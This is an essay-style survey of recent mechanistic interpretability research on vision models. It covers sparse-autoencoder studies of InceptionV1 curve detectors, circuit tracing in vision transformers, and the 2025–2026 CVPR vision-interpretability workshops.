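The circuits thread had found that its ten curve detectors left large gaps at the top of the circle of angles. Gorton trained an autoencoder with 768 features on the 96 neurons in the branch of module 3b that contains these detectors. She then showed the network drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had done. Some features responded almost exactly like the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron preferred, and these filled several of the gaps.

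Sparse autoencoders also helped with neurons that the thread had failed to explain. Olah and colleagues could not place neuron 44 of the second layer in any family. The autoencoder divided its activity among features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex stripe patterns. Neuron 376 of module 3b responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side. It contributes to two features, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

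The close match between features and known neurons supports the old account of the curve detectors, since it suggests that the ten neurons really do detect curves. But the list of neurons did not cover everything the layer represents. Microscope has no page for a feature that the network spreads over several neurons, so visitors could have looked at every neuron in the layer without finding it. Gorton thought that her examples were representative of a general trend, but she did not try to defend this systematically.

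A later experiment contradicted one of her assumptions. She had treated each branch of a module separately to save computing time, expecting a feature to stay within one branch. But when she trained an autoencoder on the whole of module 3b, many features were spread over several branches, and even the feature most concentrated in the curve detectors' branch had only about 80 per cent of its weight there. Curve features were still among the most concentrated, as Voss and colleagues had found for the neurons.

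Gorton made her feature visualizations with Lucent and found that one normalization step in its copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. She corrected the error for her own work and offered the fix to the Lucent project. Anyone who had used the uncorrected copy to continue the circuits thread would have been studying a somewhat different network. The port was therefore a less complete replacement for Lucid than it appeared, though one researcher could find and fix the error.

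Two more studies covered later parts of the network. Gorton published a preliminary exploration of module 5b in 2024, and Bozoukov examined modules 4a to 4e in 2025. For future work, Bozoukov suggests dashboards that display all the features at once, much as Microscope displayed the neurons. Research on InceptionV1 had resumed, but on a very small scale, since each study had only one author.

### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

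The curve detectors also reappeared in vision transformers, a different kind of model. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers: a classifier trained on labelled images, a version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They interpreted 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

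The researchers also compared features with neurons in a blind test, in which people rated whether a set of images shared an understandable theme. Both they and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, because many of their features represented things such as the narrow space between two objects.

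The researchers found features in the classifier's second layer for curves at particular angles, and together these features covered the full circle. They then traced how the model builds one feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts combine into lines, lines into simple curves, and lines and curves into the larger curve. InceptionV1 has a different design but builds its curve features in much the same order.

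This is some of the best evidence so far for universality, the claim that features and circuits recur across models. But the comparison of circuits covers only one feature, and curves are so common in photographs that almost any vision model might need to detect them. Some features clearly reflected the transformer's design. For example, a detector for L-shaped corners in its first layer worked only when the corner lay inside a single patch.

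To find circuits, the researchers estimated how important the connection from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* was for a score *m*:

importance = ∂*m*/∂*d* × ∂*d*/∂*u* × (*u* − *u*₀)

Here *u*₀ is the feature's median value over many images. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of *d*, *d* rises by 0.4 for each unit of *u*, and *u* is 3 instead of its median of 1, the importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. The researchers started with the most important features in the last layer and worked backwards, keeping the earlier features that most strongly affected those already chosen.

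They then measured faithfulness, or how much of the model's score the circuit preserves. If the whole model gives a class a score of 12, the circuit alone gives 10, and an empty circuit gives 2, faithfulness is (10 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 80 per cent. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Circuits made of neurons | Circuits made of features |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 61.4% | 94.1% |
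| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Neurons were especially poor units of analysis in DINOv2 and CLIP. Writing a second circuits thread about these models in terms of neurons would have been very difficult with any software.

The researchers also used the circuits to find and partly correct a flaw in the classifier, which recognized freight cars partly by the graffiti that often covers them. Removing such misleading features from seven categories made the model better at distinguishing the object from the misleading feature alone. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers found each misleading feature from a single photograph, yet the improvement was close to that of a method that analyses a category's entire training set.

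This approach simplifies the model by averaging each feature over all the patches of an image and skipping the attention layers. It can therefore show that green and round features lead to "Granny Smith", but not how attention moved information between patches. Interpreting the features also depends on human judgement.

Żukowska and colleagues addressed part of this gap in April 2026, when they mapped connections between attention heads and other components. They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. They also used the circuits against the attack that had made CLIP mistake a labelled apple for an iPod. From pairs of images with and without misleading text, they estimated the direction *v* in which the text shifts the activations of each component in the circuit. They then calculated

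*h*′ = *h* − *α* · max(0, *c*) · *v*

where *h* is the original activation, *c* is the amount of *v* it contains, and *α* is the strength of the correction. At a strength of 1, the correction removes an amount of 3 completely and leaves an amount of −3 alone. It therefore weakens the effect of the text without pushing the model in the opposite direction. Five years after Goh and colleagues demonstrated the weakness, researchers could trace it to particular connections and reduce it.

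### Models that combine images with text or actions

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, published for the ICLR conference in 2025, summarizes findings on one of them, LLaVA. At the positions holding image patches, activations gradually come to resemble words for the object in the patch. In experiments that blocked attention between positions, layers 1 to 10 seemed to process the broader context and layers 15 to 24 to pick out details of specific objects.

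Researchers have also found a cleaner way to create the corrupted images that such experiments need. They change a cat into a dog, which alters the concept but leaves a natural picture, instead of covering the cat or adding noise.

According to the 2025 review, nobody had yet applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language models. By 2026, Ferrando and colleagues had trained them on the image-processing parts of two such models, and others had moved on to related methods. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, which use a small number of active features to imitate a layer's computation rather than only rewrite its activations, as a sparse autoencoder does. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests a multi-layer version on vision transformers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) extends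 mechanistic methods to models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements.

Transcoders were first used on language models, so this work brings a language-model method to vision. In 2021, Olah had taken ideas the other way, from vision to language. The work also makes it harder to say what counts as vision research. A study of how LLaVA processes a picture of a cat concerns vision, but most of the layers it examines belong to a language model.

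### What the CVPR workshops indicate

In June 2025, CVPR hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. Its organisers, mostly from universities, had posted a proposal, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, on the funding site Manifund. They knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a computer vision conference. They wrote that interest in vision was growing, but that most interpretability research was shifting to language models and the vision community was still smaller. They attributed this to the traditionally close ties between language processing and safety research. They did not name a lack of tools as the cause, although they planned a tutorial on practical tools and invited Joseph to teach it.

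The safety community gave language far more attention than vision, but it did not abandon vision. Neel Nanda, who had advised newcomers to prefer language models, recommended that the organisers apply for money on the site and contributed a little himself. He wanted mechanistic interpretability to thrive as an academic field. Others in the community did technical work on vision. In the forum post *A Suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, the developers released eight autoencoders for a vision transformer, each with 65,536 features, to save others the "drudgery" of training them. They cautioned that they had not established any of their findings rigorously.

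CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) lists 11 workshop papers. Three are about convolutional networks, including Bozoukov's on InceptionV1, and the others cover vision transformers, CLIP, image generators and the human visual cortex. Rott Shaham and Dravid organised a full-day successor, held on 4 June 2026 (Rott Shaham and Dravid, *How Do Vision Models Work?*, 2026). CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026) also lists 11 papers.

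The equal numbers don't prove that research stayed level. The *How Do Vision Models Work* (HOW) workshop's page describes the 2026 event as a follow-up with a broader focus, and several of the event's papers study which parts of an image influenced a decision rather than the computation inside the model. The number of mechanistic papers, narrowly defined, may have fallen.

The lists also leave out many contributions. The MIV workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025) offered one track for the published proceedings and a second that also accepted work already published elsewhere. Joseph's study of steering CLIP with sparse autoencoders was in the second track, so it is missing from the list of 11. The HOW workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) offered the same choice. A researcher with a strong result would also normally prefer the main conference, as the Yonsei group did with NeurIPS.

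For scale, the general workshop on mechanistic interpretability at NeurIPS 2025 drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next one, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. That attendance figure can't be compared directly with the number of papers at the vision workshop. The vision workshop's programmes show that a vision community exists and can fill a workshop two years in a row, but not how large it is or whether it grew.

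Academic computer vision also has longer-running meetings on explanation in general. XAI4CV (2026), a workshop on explainable AI for computer vision, held its fifth edition the day before the HOW workshop. At a similar event, the eXCV Workshop (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer presented VITAL, a new method for making feature visualizations more understandable. Feature visualization was Lucid's central technique, and researchers were still improving it four years after Lucid's last release.

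### Why researchers still call vision understudied

Despite all this activity, papers still describe the subject as neglected. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write that the internal workings of vision models "remain understudied", especially in relation to fine-tuning and robustness. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9 per cent to as much as 75.3 per cent but did not help with noisy ones. Sparse autoencoders showed almost no change in how similarly the model represented a photograph and its blurred copy, but the fine-tuned model reached the right category in an earlier layer.

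Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, also call sparse autoencoders understudied in vision, and Żukowska and colleagues say the same of circuits defined by connections. These claims deserve some caution because authors have to explain why their paper is needed, and they usually do so by pointing to a gap in the literature. The claims also differ in scope, and a field can be active while neglecting one method or question. But several separate groups make the same comparison with language models, and the workshop's organisers, who knew the field well, agreed with it.

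A count of papers by type of model would be better evidence, but there does not appear to be a defensible one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that keyword searches work badly. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned 23 publications for 2024, and a similar search in another database returned 24. Broader terms mostly returned medical research, such as mechanistic models of brain tumours. The survey concludes that finding the relevant papers would require careful selection by hand.

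A search for the exact phrase would also miss some of the most relevant vision papers. The phrase is not in the abstracts of the Berkeley study of CLIP, Gorton's paper on InceptionV1 or the Yonsei study of vision transformers. Language researchers probably use it more often, given where the community moved, so the search would probably exaggerate the difference between the two fields.

*Vision Language Models* (2025) suggests a better method. It sorts 26,104 abstracts from CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS into 35 categories by matching word patterns, and a paper can belong to more than one category. Someone could add patterns for interpretability and check a sample by hand, but they would still have to decide whether a heat map over a photograph counts as interpretability, and whether a study of LLaVA counts as vision, language or both.

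They would also have to report both totals and shares. Suppose that researchers publish 20 papers on vision models and 20 on language models in one year, and 40 and 200 a few years later. Vision's share falls from 50 to 17 per cent, although the number of vision papers has doubled. Whether a researcher sees vision falling behind or growing would depend on whether they compare it with language or follow it alone.
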